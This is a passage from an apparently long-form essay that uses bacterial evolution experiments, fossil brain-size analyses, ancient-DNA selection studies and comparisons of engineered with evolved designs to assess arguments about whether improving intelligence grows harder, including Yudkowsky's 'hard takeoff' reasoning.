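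To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain whose colonies have a different color, and count each strain before and after they compete. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria grow at 1.5 times the ancestor's rate during the competition.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, used a formula that fits the first 50,000 generations well. Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

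w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Under this power law, fitness keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly. The table shows how long the law predicts each gain of 0.1 will take.

| Rise in fitness | Generations for this rise | Total generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 340 | 340 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 790 | 1,130 |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 1,750 | 2,880 |
| 1.3 to 1.4 | 3,630 | 6,510 |
| 1.4 to 1.5 | 7,160 | 13,670 |
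| 1.5 to 1.6 | 13,480 | 27,150 |
| 1.6 to 1.7 | 24,420 | 51,560 |

Each gain takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and the last takes about 70 times as long as the first. But fitness shows no sign of reaching an upper limit. The team ran more than 1,100 further competitions with nine of the populations, and average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9%, and a rival formula with an upper limit 1.3%.

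One reason for the slowdown is that a helpful mutation tends to raise fitness less in a bacterium that is already fitter. *Epistasis*, a 2026 article, describes a possible mechanism. Cells make what they need through chains of enzymes, and improving one enzyme eventually leaves another as the bottleneck. In simulations of *E. coli* metabolism, later mutations therefore raised growth less than earlier ones.

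Helpful mutations have also become scarcer. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) inserted pieces of DNA into every gene of the ancestor and of bacteria from generation 50,000. The share of harmful insertions changed little, but the share of helpful ones fell sharply. An insertion usually disables a gene, so the experiment mostly measured what the bacteria could gain by losing functions, not by acquiring new ones.

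It is less clear that returns are still falling. In *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Good and Desai (2014) found that nearly two-thirds of the fitness gained in 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000, but that about half of the mutations came after the first 10,000. They showed that very different models can produce the same slowing fitness curve, and used the mutation counts to rule many of them out. The data fitted an early burst of diminishing returns, followed by a long period in which the range of available improvements stayed the same. Returns in that later period would be low but steady.

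Later evidence is consistent with this. Fitness rose by 2.4% between generations 40,000 and 50,000 and by 2.7% over the next 10,000, although the measurements are too noisy to rule out the slight slowdown the power law predicts. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) reports that the distribution of helpful mutations across the genome changed abruptly between generations 15,000 and 20,000, around the time fitness gains slowed.

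A larger supply of mutations has helped surprisingly little. Three of the nine populations evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the ancestor's and became the three fittest, but a typical pair of populations still differs in fitness by only several percent. Because bacteria reproduce asexually, most of the extra helpful mutations disappear in competition with others.

Early gains can even hinder later ones. The least fit of the nine populations also gained the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although it might seem to have had the most room to improve. Pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places had caused an unusual number of its mutations. According to *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability*, more mutations of this kind were associated with higher fitness in the first 4,000 generations but with lower fitness after that. Lenski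 and colleagues suggest that such mutations may have left the population with fewer ways to improve, though they call this a conjecture.

The general trend does not depend on how researchers calculate fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, measured it per daily cycle instead of per generation and found the same long-term pattern, although the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* followed 12 yeast populations in two environments and found a similar decline. Fitness kept rising, but the capacity for further gains generally fell.

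Higher fitness in these experiments means greater success against a competitor, not greater ability in general. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved *E. coli* produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger.

The experiment continues. The Barrick Lab froze samples from generation 80,000 in August 2024 (*80,000 Generations*), and the populations resumed growth at Michigan State University from generation 82,000 (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*). Researchers could use the frozen samples to test the power law's prediction of a gain of about 2.8% between generations 60,000 and 80,000.

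The bacteria show that evolution can continue for a very long time under steeply diminishing returns. But each population has about 30 million cells, so rare mutations keep turning up. The human lineage, with about 10,000 breeding individuals, would have waited much longer for any particular mutation. The bacteria also live in an unchanging environment, where the biggest improvements should come first. Hominins faced changing surroundings and other hominins, both of which could create new opportunities for improvement.

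### Maize and guppies

Selection on a sexual species can produce a much steadier response than the fast early gains and long slowdown seen in the bacteria. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for oily kernels, and each year they planted seed only from the oiliest ears. Oil rose fairly steadily from less than 5% of the kernel to more than 20% after about 100 generations.

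Cathy Laurie and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 50 places in the maize genome affected oil content, most of them only slightly. These accounted for about half of the genetic variation, so there were probably many more. The team concluded that the response to selection was so smooth and lasted so long because so many places were involved. As in the example with 10,000 sites, many weak variants together kept the trait changing.

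But oil content is a much simpler trait than intelligence. A plant can raise it by growing a larger embryo relative to the rest of the kernel. Brain size could plausibly respond in the same way, but improvements in how a brain processes information might not.

In a 2013 study, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. They let pairs breed, measured the parents' brains relative to their bodies, and raised the next generation from the pairs with the largest or smallest brains. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% bigger than in the small-brained lines.

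Large-brained females did better in a test in which fish had to learn to tell two symbols from four to get food, but large-brained males did not. Drawbacks of the larger brains included smaller guts (about 20% smaller in males and 8% in females) and 19% fewer young in the first brood. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the learning test was good evidence of better cognition.

Two generations are too few to show whether returns diminish, but brain size changed quickly in that time. If half of the difference came from growth in the large-brained lines, their brains grew by about 4.5%. The human lineage took about 6,000 generations, on average, to gain as much, assuming that its brains tripled in three million years. Hominin brains could probably have grown much faster if the benefits of larger ones had outweighed the drawbacks. Their actual pace may therefore depend mainly on how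 quickly the benefits increased or the drawbacks shrank, for example because of a better diet. In that case, the pace is poor evidence of how hard brains were to improve.

### How steep the curve could have been

Suppose, for illustration, that the human lineage made seven equal gains in intelligence after the split from chimpanzees, each in about 43,000 generations. Suppose also that by the end, one extra standard deviation of intelligence brought 32% more surviving young, which would be very strong selection. If each gain took twice as much selection as the one before, roughly as in the bacteria, the last took 64 times as much selection as the first. To keep the gains coming at the same rate, the advantage of one extra standard deviation would have had to rise from 0.5% to 32%. That is a large increase, but selection could have worked at either strength.

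If each gain took ten times as much selection as the one before, the last took a million times as much as the first. The advantage at the start would have been about 0.00003%. Over 43,000 generations, selection that weak would move average intelligence by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, while chance alone would typically move it by about two standard deviations in a population of 10,000. Such weak selection could not have produced a steady trend, so Yudkowsky's argument rules out a curve this steep. The argument also makes a large drop in each mutation's advantage unlikely wherever progress depended on long sequences of new parts.

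The argument does not rule out that each gain in intelligence was twice as hard as the last, or that difficulty rose more slowly than that. But repeated doubling is exponential growth, which is what people who expect an intelligence fizzle predict. The hominin record also cannot rule out that difficulty rises more steeply just above the human level. How sharply returns could have diminished below that level depends largely on how much selection on hominin brains strengthened.

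## What do fossils and genes show about selection on the human brain?

Fossil skulls give a rough record of brain size over three million years, and ancient DNA shows which gene variants became more common in the last 10,000 or so. Researchers have to infer selection from these changes because neither source records it directly. They disagree even about the pattern of brain growth. Some find that it accelerated, others find that it came in bursts, and one recent analysis found that random change fits the skulls better than steady selection does.

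### Growth and standstill in the fossil record

Researchers estimate endocranial volume, the volume inside the braincase, by measuring how much water a cast displaces or by taking measurements from a CT scan. Most skulls are damaged, so both methods involve some reconstruction. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, mention a Javan skull that measured 870 ml by one method and 959 ml by the other. This 10% gap is about one standard deviation of brain size among living people.

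*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier data sets into one series of 233 specimens. Averaged over intervals of 100,000 years, brain size was roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and then rose until 1.5 million years ago. It was level again until 0.7 million years ago, then rose until about 10,000 years ago.

This pattern partly depends on the length of the intervals. With intervals of 50,000 years, Gingerich could not distinguish the two periods of growth from random change. With intervals of 200,000 years, growth still had a clear direction, but the level periods looked random. A single line through all the data shows only steady growth. Gingerich preferred 100,000 years because the fossils' dates are typically uncertain by about that much.

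Püschel and colleagues used 285 braincases to separate changes in brain size within each species from differences between species, taking body weight into account. Because many dates, body weights and evolutionary relationships are uncertain, they repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species, and that this growth was faster in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens* than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*. It was fastest in Neanderthals. After allowing for body weight and growth within species, they found no further trend from one species to the next.

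Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found acceleration, but they worked from species averages. They used data on other primates to predict each hominin's brain volume from its body weight, and examined how the excess over that prediction changed over time. The best of their four models combined a trend toward larger brains with acceleration. A steady trend fitted clearly worse, but acceleration without a consistent trend fitted almost as well. With only nine hominin species, the analysis could not firmly distinguish acceleration with a trend from acceleration without one.

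Tattersall and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from Püschel and colleagues. They argue that brain size increased mostly when new species appeared, and often stayed the same in between. In Africa, they see no consistent growth from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago, and then a jump to an average of 1,227 ml when *H. heidelbergensis* appeared around 600,000 years ago.

Part of this disagreement is about where one species ends and the next begins. On Java, average brain volume rose from 917 ml in skulls more than a million years old to 986 ml in those from around 500,000 years ago and 1,148 ml in those from around 110,000 years ago. This is 25% growth within one species if all the skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, but most of it becomes a difference between species if the youngest skulls belong to a separate one, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible.

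Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested directly for steady selection. They recorded the positions of landmarks on the outside of 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones, and sorted the skulls into eight groups by species and age. They compared six models of change along the lines to modern humans and Neanderthals. These included gradual selection in a constant direction, a random walk (in which each step is equally likely to go either way), and models of stasis (in which group averages scatter around a fixed value).

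For the main change in braincase shape on the human line, the random walk received 96% of the statistical support and gradual selection less than 4%. For overall braincase size, stasis received 84%. The results for Neanderthals were similar. Size on the human line rose as far as *H. heidelbergensis* and then fell, and stasis can fit that pattern quite well because it models size as scatter around an average.

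The human line in this study has only six groups. A real trend could easily go undetected over the five steps between them, because several changes in the same direction can also occur by chance. The scoring also penalizes models with more adjustable numbers, and gradual selection has one more than a random walk. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may lack the data to test more complex patterns, such as short bursts of selection between long periods of stasis. The earliest group contains just two skulls, and leaving it out changed which models best fitted the Neanderthal line.

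The results of Gingerich, Püschel and colleagues, and Hubbe and Harvati are all evidence against constant, weak selection for larger brains, which is roughly what *Hard takeoff* assumed. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains may have grown when a constraint eased, for example when meat and cooking made it easier to meet the brain's energy needs. The speed at which guppy brains grew under selection pointed to the same explanation.

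### Size, shape and body weight

The studies also measure different things. Hubbe and Harvati scaled all the skulls to the same size before comparing their shapes, so a skull that grew equally in every direction would show no change. Neanderthals came close to this, because their brains became about as large as those of modern humans while their skulls kept the long, low shape of their ancestors' skulls. The modern human skull became rounder. Landmarks on the outside of a skull also reflect brow ridges and other bony features that have little to do with the brain.

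The choice between absolute size and size relative to the body matters even more. The table uses Miller and colleagues' averages and predictions.

| Species | Female body weight (kg) | Brain volume (ml) | Volume predicted from body weight (ml) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 30 | 464 | 295 | 57% |
| *Homo habilis* | 32 | 609 | 307 | 98% |
| *Homo erectus* | 57 | 969 | 438 | 121% |
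| Neanderthals | 65 | 1,426 | 474 | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 57 | 1,478 | 438 | 238% |

From *H. habilis* to *H. erectus*, brain volume rose by 59%, but body weight nearly doubled, so brain volume relative to that predicted from body weight rose by only 11%. From *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens*, body weight did not change, and both measures rose by 53%. Brain volume therefore grew by a similar proportion in both steps, but most of the growth relative to body weight came in the second. The body weights are uncertain because the *H. habilis* figure comes from two specimens and the *H. erectus* figure from four.

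Miller and colleagues note that absolute brain volume predicts cognitive ability across primates better than measures that correct for body weight. Absolute volume may therefore be the better guide to how intelligence changed over time. The two studies that found acceleration measured relative size, but an earlier analysis that Miller and colleagues build on also found acceleration in absolute volume.

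### How little selection the growth required

Gingerich's figures make it possible to estimate the minimum selection needed to produce the human brain. The natural logarithm of brain volume rose by about 0.416 per million years. Its standard deviation among living people is about 0.1, so the average rose by about 4.16 standard deviations per million years. At 25 years per generation, that is about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, or about 13 over the full 127,600 generations.

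Animal and plant breeders relate such a change to selection with a simple equation:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a population's average from one generation to the next. S is the difference between the parents' average and the average of their whole generation. Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. If heritability is one half, an R of 0.0001 standard deviations requires an S of 0.0002.

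That is a tiny amount. If brain sizes follow a bell curve, removing the individual with the smallest brain out of every 20,000 raises the average of the rest by about 0.0002 standard deviations. In a population of 10,000, this means one death every two generations. Even if all the growth happened in Gingerich's two growth periods, which cover about 1.2 of the 3.2 million years, losing about one individual in 7,000 would have been enough.

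Chance alone would probably not have been enough. In a population of N breeding individuals, random differences in who has children typically move the average by √(h² × t/N) standard deviations over t generations. With 10,000 individuals and 127,600 generations, that comes to about 2.5 standard deviations, far short of 13. This assumes that new mutations kept replacing lost variation and that the population never became much smaller for long.

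The calculation makes it unlikely that chance alone enlarged the brain, even though a random walk fitted Hubbe and Harvati's data on shape. Their model takes its step size from the data, so a good fit doesn't show that chance could produce steps that large. Selection that reversed direction from time to time would also look like a random walk.

One death in 20,000 is a minimum, and actual selection could have been far stronger. Suppose selection raised average brain size by 0.1 standard deviations in one generation and lowered it by 0.0998 in the next. The net change would average 0.0001 per generation, which matches the fossil record, but selection in each generation would have been about a thousand times as strong as the net change suggests.

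Gingerich's data suggest reversals like these. The shorter the interval between two fossils, the faster the apparent rate of change. Extrapolating to a single generation gives a rate of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. At that rate, with no reversals, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. This estimate is probably too high, because many dates have only one or two skulls, so differences between individuals look like changes in the population. When Gingerich averaged the skulls over 100,000-year intervals, the estimate fell to 0.009, still almost 90 times the net rate.

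Opposing pressures can also cancel within a single generation. If cleverer individuals found more food but larger brains used most of the extra, selection on both intelligence and brain size could be intense while brain size barely changed. Selection could also have improved the brain's wiring without changing its volume, which would leave little sign in a fossil braincase.

The net change in brain size therefore cannot show how much selection occurred in total. Yudkowsky may be right that the brain-size graph shows no slowdown, but the graph records only net change. The fossils are compatible both with selection that stayed weak throughout and with selection that became hundreds of times stronger.

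### A model in which fertility drives brain growth

Large brains may have evolved without direct selection for brain size. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulated a population of females whose genes control how much energy goes to growing the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body at each age.

In the model, brain tissue lets a female learn and remember skills, and skills help her obtain energy. She may have to find food alone or with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner to compete with another pair. The energy she gains supports further growth, including that of ovarian follicles ready to release eggs. Only the number of these follicles directly affects her fertility, and her chance of survival is fixed.

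Selection therefore acts directly only on follicles. But a female who grows a larger brain when young can gather more energy as an adult, and so have more follicles later in life. Under the right conditions, genes that increase late fertility also increase brain size, so the two increase together. In the simulation that ends with modern humans, adult brain mass evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

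Brains reach that size only if females face many environmental challenges alone and the returns to learning diminish weakly. In the modern human case, these solitary challenges make up 60% of the total. Weakly diminishing returns mean that a female who already has many skills still gains much energy from learning more. In the scenarios that match *H. erectus* and earlier species, returns diminish strongly. González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture could have kept returns high in later species by giving skilled individuals more to learn.

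In this model, competition between individuals can start an arms race, but the energy costs prevent brains from staying human-sized. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. Both results conflict with popular theories in which social life drove brain growth.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, call the large brain a "spandrel", a biologists' term for a by-product of selection on something else. A by-product can still be useful, and in the model the brain provides the skills. They also point out that the lack of direct selection on brains follows from the model's assumptions. If cleverer females were also better at escaping predators, for example, selection would act on their brains directly. González-Forero contrasts the result with an earlier analysis that found direct selection on brain size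 but assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

The evidence for the model is mixed. It reproduces adult brain size, a long childhood and an adolescence. But the researchers chose the mix of challenges for each species to make adult brain and body sizes match, so that match doesn't test the model. The simulated paths to those sizes are less convincing, because brains reach Neanderthal size much too early and those on the way to *H. habilis* swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

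The model is still useful because it separates the difficulty of gaining skill from the value of having it. In the model, an adult's skill is proportional to brain size. If extra skill soon stops bringing in extra energy, brains stop growing, even though further growth would add just as much skill as before. In that case, we could not tell from a pause in brain growth, such as the one Gingerich found between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago, whether intelligence had become harder to improve.

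### Selection in ancient and modern DNA

Genetic data can reveal selection that left no mark on the skull. In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued that human genetic evolution had recently sped up about a hundredfold. They searched the DNA of living people for long, unbroken stretches that many of them share. Such a stretch suggests that a variant spread quickly, before recombination could break up the DNA around it. They found so many recent cases that, if variants had always spread at that rate, humans and chimpanzees would differ in far more places than they do.

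They attributed the acceleration to population growth. A population a hundred times as large produces a hundred times as many new mutations, and so a hundred times as many helpful ones. Their explanation concerns the supply of helpful variants, not the strength of selection on brains, and it applies mainly to the last 40,000 years, long after brains had reached their modern size.

Ancient DNA provides a more direct test of selection. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common it was, after accounting for ancestry. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, and estimated thousands more. Earlier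 studies of this kind had each found at most 21.

The typical advantage at these places in the genome was about 0.9%. Over 400 generations, or 10,000 years, an advantage of that size could take a variant from 0.5% of the population to about 13%, but not to 100%. This helps explain how selection can be widespread even though new variants have rarely swept through the whole species.

Dutchen's summary for Harvard, *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* (2026), presents the result as an acceleration. The result supports the view that recent selection was widespread, and Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune and metabolic traits became stronger in the Bronze Age. But the result does not confirm a hundredfold acceleration. Recent selection is hard to compare with selection a million years ago because ancient DNA makes recent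 selection much easier to detect.

The number of cases of selection found also depends heavily on the method. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) studied 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions and found 31 clear signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe. They think selection acted on many more variants too weakly for their test to detect, but consider it unresolved how accurately other studies can identify those variants.

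The most relevant evidence about the brain comes from polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. Akbari and colleagues report that variants that predict better cognitive performance today became more common, and that some of the scores they studied changed by about one standard deviation. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. A separate score, based on fast-evolving stretches of DNA linked to language, stayed flat.

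If a score accounts for a tenth of the differences between people in a trait, a change of one standard deviation in the score corresponds to only about a third of a standard deviation in the trait. Researchers also estimate the effects of the variants from people in modern industrial societies. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear how these effects relate to what helped people survive in the past. A variant linked to test scores today might have spread because it affected growth or resistance to disease.

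Migration can produce false signals of selection as well. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans because they eat better. Variants that happen to be common in the north will then seem to increase height, and a score built from them will rise wherever people with northern ancestry move in. Each error may be tiny, but the score adds up thousands of them. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, based on more than 1,600 ancient genomes, concluded that height differences between northern and southern Europe reflect ancestry from the Eurasian steppe rather than selection.

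To reduce this problem, Colbran and colleagues used estimates of variants' effects from Europeans to test 33 traits for selection in other populations. Signals for body mass and bone density appeared only when they tested Europeans, and they could not rule out that those signals were false. They reported no signal for any cognitive trait.

Other results are also reasons for caution about the cognitive scores. Akbari and colleagues found that the individual variants with the clearest signs of selection were no more likely than comparable variants to affect mental or psychiatric traits, although they were much more likely to affect blood and immunity. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia during the past 15,000 years. The rise in the cognitive scores may be real, since selection could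 have acted on many variants too weakly to be detected in each one, but it is not yet good evidence that people became more intelligent.

The Akbari study also does not cover the period when the brain expanded. Whale reports in *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* that David Reich, a geneticist who worked on the study, describes the time between one and two million years ago as the most important in human evolution and says that ancient DNA cannot be used to study it.

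Comparisons with Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group, give evidence from somewhat further back. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* examined stretches of DNA that barely changed in other vertebrates but changed quickly in the human lineage. Only 8% of the human changes were absent from both extinct groups, so most of the changes probably arose before the lineages separated. They also clustered in time, which suggests bursts of evolution. But some may have spread through a bias in the way cells repair DNA, without helping anyone survive. Researchers do not know what most of the changes do.

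### A primate brain on a larger scale

Cell counts from modern human brains suggest what kind of change selection had to make. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that human brains have about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. They described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. By this account, humans have more neurons than other apes because their brains are larger, not because their neurons are packed differently.

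The same paper estimated that the human brain is only about 10% heavier than expected for a primate of human body weight. Miller and colleagues dispute this figure because the calculation didn't account for how closely the species are related and included humans among the primates used to predict the human value. When they left out all hominins, the human brain was 238% larger than predicted.

The two findings are compatible if the brain grew far more than the body but kept its internal proportions. Miller and colleagues found that it largely did. The neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, is very large for a human body but not unusually large for a brain of that size. The cerebellum, which helps control movement and contributes to thinking, grew relative to the rest of the brain, but in early apes, long before the first hominins.

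Many small genetic changes can increase overall brain size in parallel, which helps explain how selection could have tripled the brain so quickly. This also weakens Yudkowsky's floor argument, which applies mainly to new parts that have to evolve one at a time.

But brains with similar proportions may still have different circuits. Volumes and cell counts leave out most of the connections between neurons, and Miller and colleagues did not measure smaller regions such as the prefrontal cortex separately. Language, for example, might have required a few changes in wiring that were much harder to evolve than the extra volume.

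### What brain size says about cognition

Two small-brained species show that brain size and behavior may be only loosely connected. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 560 ml. Skulls of about the same age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have braincases of 1,375 and 1,467 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, the small Indonesian species, had a brain only slightly larger than the chimpanzee average of 405 ml. Gingerich left both species out of the analysis because they lie outside the lineage that led to modern humans. Tattersall and colleagues also left them out of their account of brain growth in *Homo*.

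Archaeologists found stone tools alongside the remains of *H. floresiensis*, which suggests that a brain the size of a chimpanzee's was enough to make them. The first stone tools also suggest that toolmaking did not require a large brain. Tattersall and colleagues attribute them to australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus*, and note that brains did not grow when the tools appeared. The team that discovered *H. naledi* argues that the species buried its dead, but other researchers doubt that the evidence shows deliberate burial.

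Both species also had small bodies, so their brains were less small relative to body size. Making simple tools may require much less intelligence than, say, planning a hunt several days ahead. The tools therefore show that a small brain could support one demanding skill, but they don't show that *H. floresiensis* was as intelligent as larger-brained hominins.

Differences within *H. sapiens* also suggest that brain size and intelligence are only loosely linked. Average brain volume fell from 1,499 ml in 29 skulls from the late Ice Age to 1,330 ml in a modern sample of more than 500, a drop of 11%, or more than one standard deviation. People invented farming, writing and mathematics during or after that decline. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols needed less brain tissue than older ways of thinking, but have no direct evidence for this. If the cognitive scores from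 ancient DNA can be taken at face value, predicted ability rose while brains shrank.

Larger primate brains tend to have more neurons, and absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability across primate species. The threefold difference in brain size between *Australopithecus* and modern humans almost certainly reflects a large difference in intelligence. Differences of 10 or 20% are much less informative, but we would have to rely on differences of about that size to tell whether progress was slowing.

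## How much does deliberate design outdo blind selection?

Even if researchers knew exactly how hard it was for natural selection to improve intelligence, it might be easier or harder for engineers. Yudkowsky compares the effort that evolution and engineers need for each further step in capability. He argues that engineers should need less at every step, although evolution has a long head start.

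Deliberate design outdoes blind selection partly because engineers have foresight, which selection lacks. Engineers can also work backward from a machine's purpose to the parts it needs, and apply a principle from one design to the next, whereas every intermediate form in evolution has to survive and breed. Yudkowsky therefore expects selection to get stuck in places where engineers would make steady progress, and rarely the reverse.

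Yudkowsky gives the example of a freely turning wheel. Wheels are efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. But they have evolved only a handful of times, at the scale of molecules. A larger wheel would have to grow from living tissue, with blood and nerves reaching a part that never stops turning. It would also have to evolve through partial wheels, which are no use to an animal, whereas a person building a cart needs only the finished cart to work.

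Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop vision, movement and memory before engineers attempted any of them. Yudkowsky finds this head start less daunting than its length suggests, because helpful genetic variants take so long to spread.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A generation of selection and a year of engineering have no common unit, so which takes less effort depends on whether we count years, energy or designs tested. Engineering could also take less effort at every step, yet become harder more quickly. Suppose that evolution needs 1,000 units of effort for each of four steps, and that engineers need 1, 10, 100 and 900. The engineers' effort rises 900-fold while evolution's stays level. For a machine improving itself, that rise could matter more than how little effort the first step takes.

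### Eighty years and then ninety

Yudkowsky imagines engineers taking 80 years to build an AI that is as intelligent as *Homo erectus* but cannot yet help much with its own development, and then another 90 years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished if this happened, because evolution took far longer to produce *H. erectus* from scratch than to get from there to modern humans.

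Brains are roughly 500 million years old, and the step from *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens* took about 1.7 million years. If engineering followed the same proportions, engineers who took 80 years to reach *H. erectus* would need only about three more months to reach *H. sapiens*. In the invented history, engineers are instead about six million times as fast as evolution before *H. erectus* and 19,000 times as fast afterward, so their curve is lower throughout but has a very different shape.

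Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but unlikely, because nothing we have observed suggests such an irregularity. He also points out that humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain anatomy. Engineers who could build a *H. erectus* brain would already have a working cortex, a cerebellum and a system for recognizing objects. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and finds it hard to believe that anyone could bake the cake but not make the icing.

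The argument from time is weaker than it looks, because years are a poor measure of the amount of selection. If selection on brains was about 330 times as strong after *H. erectus* as it had been on average before, the amounts of selection needed for the two steps would be in the ratio of 80 to 90. The fossils do not rule out an increase of that size.

The argument from anatomy applies mainly to engineers who copy the brain. Yudkowsky says that if the 80 and 90 years did come to pass, he would conclude that engineers had matched *H. erectus* by a quite different route, much as chess programs beat people without playing the way people do. AI has developed by a different route. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match people in every area. AI systems have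 not passed through a stage like *H. erectus*, so the small anatomical gap between apes and humans is weak evidence about how much work remains.

People sometimes make a similar argument from differences within our own species. They argue that because the brains of the least and most intelligent people look almost the same, AI may cross the whole human range almost at once. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that the most intelligent people may have better copies of the same design rather than a better design.

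Grace compares this to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank might become very fast after an afternoon's work, while someone who has just built their first slow car could need two centuries of engineering to reach the same speed.

Harmful mutations could produce this kind of variation among people. Suppose people carry an average of about 1,000 variants that each slightly impair the brain, with a standard deviation of about 32. Someone two standard deviations below the average would carry about 60 fewer of them and might be much more intelligent, without having any improvement that others lack. How much people differ depends on the balance between new mutations, which add such variants, and selection, which removes them. People would therefore differ just as much whether the underlying design were easy or almost impossible to improve.

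Grace's point depends on how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations, which was uncertain when she wrote. It would also fail if the harm done by a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of designing an equally large improvement. A reader suggested that computers might also quickly become better copies of their own design. Grace answered that the best existing AI is already the best that people know how to build, so it can't be a broken copy of a better design. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is better evidence, because it probably reflects changes to the design.

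### Evolved and engineered products

Selection has some advantages over engineers. It runs enormous numbers of trials at once. Each flask in Lenski's experiment produces about 500 million new bacteria a day, and each one is a test of its genome. The tests happen in the real environment, so a variant cannot succeed by exploiting a flaw in a simulation. Selection can also improve a brain without anyone understanding how brains work.

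Whether evolution or engineering produces better results depends on the task. Commercial solar panels turn about 20% of the sunlight that falls on them into electricity, while crops typically store 1% or less of a year's sunlight. This comparison unfairly favors the panels, because plants also store the energy they capture. In 2011 Robert Blankenship and colleagues made it fairer by assuming that the panels' electricity was used to make hydrogen. The panels were still more efficient over a year, but plants in ideal conditions came within a factor of two or three.

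Airliners cruise at about 900 kilometres per hour, roughly eight times the fastest speed measured for swifts in level flight. But birds do better at small sizes. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs less than a kilogram, flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing. A model airplane that crossed the Atlantic in 2003 weighed about five kilograms and covered 3,000 kilometres.

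Large electric motors turn more than 95% of the energy they receive into motion, compared with about 25% for muscle. But ATP synthase, a rotary motor found in living cells, is also close to perfectly efficient, and it is only about 20 millionths of a millimetre long. Nobody has built a motor that small that works nearly as well.

Engineers tend to outdo evolution by a wide margin when they can pursue one goal and drop the others. A solar panel, unlike a plant, does not have to grow from a seed, repair itself or reproduce. Evolved designs do best when something very small has to meet many requirements.

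Many of the requirements on brains have nothing to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the adult brain has to run on about 20 watts. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres per second, and neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, whereas processors run at billions of cycles per second. Genewein and colleagues add that digital systems can have much larger working memories, move to better hardware, and directly share what they learn. Engineers can also copy a trained system exactly, whereas every child has to start learning from scratch.

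Machines have different limits from human brains, and a gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation, which represents quantities as continuous values instead of digits, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they can exchange so little information, and that machines without this limit might not learn to form such ideas.

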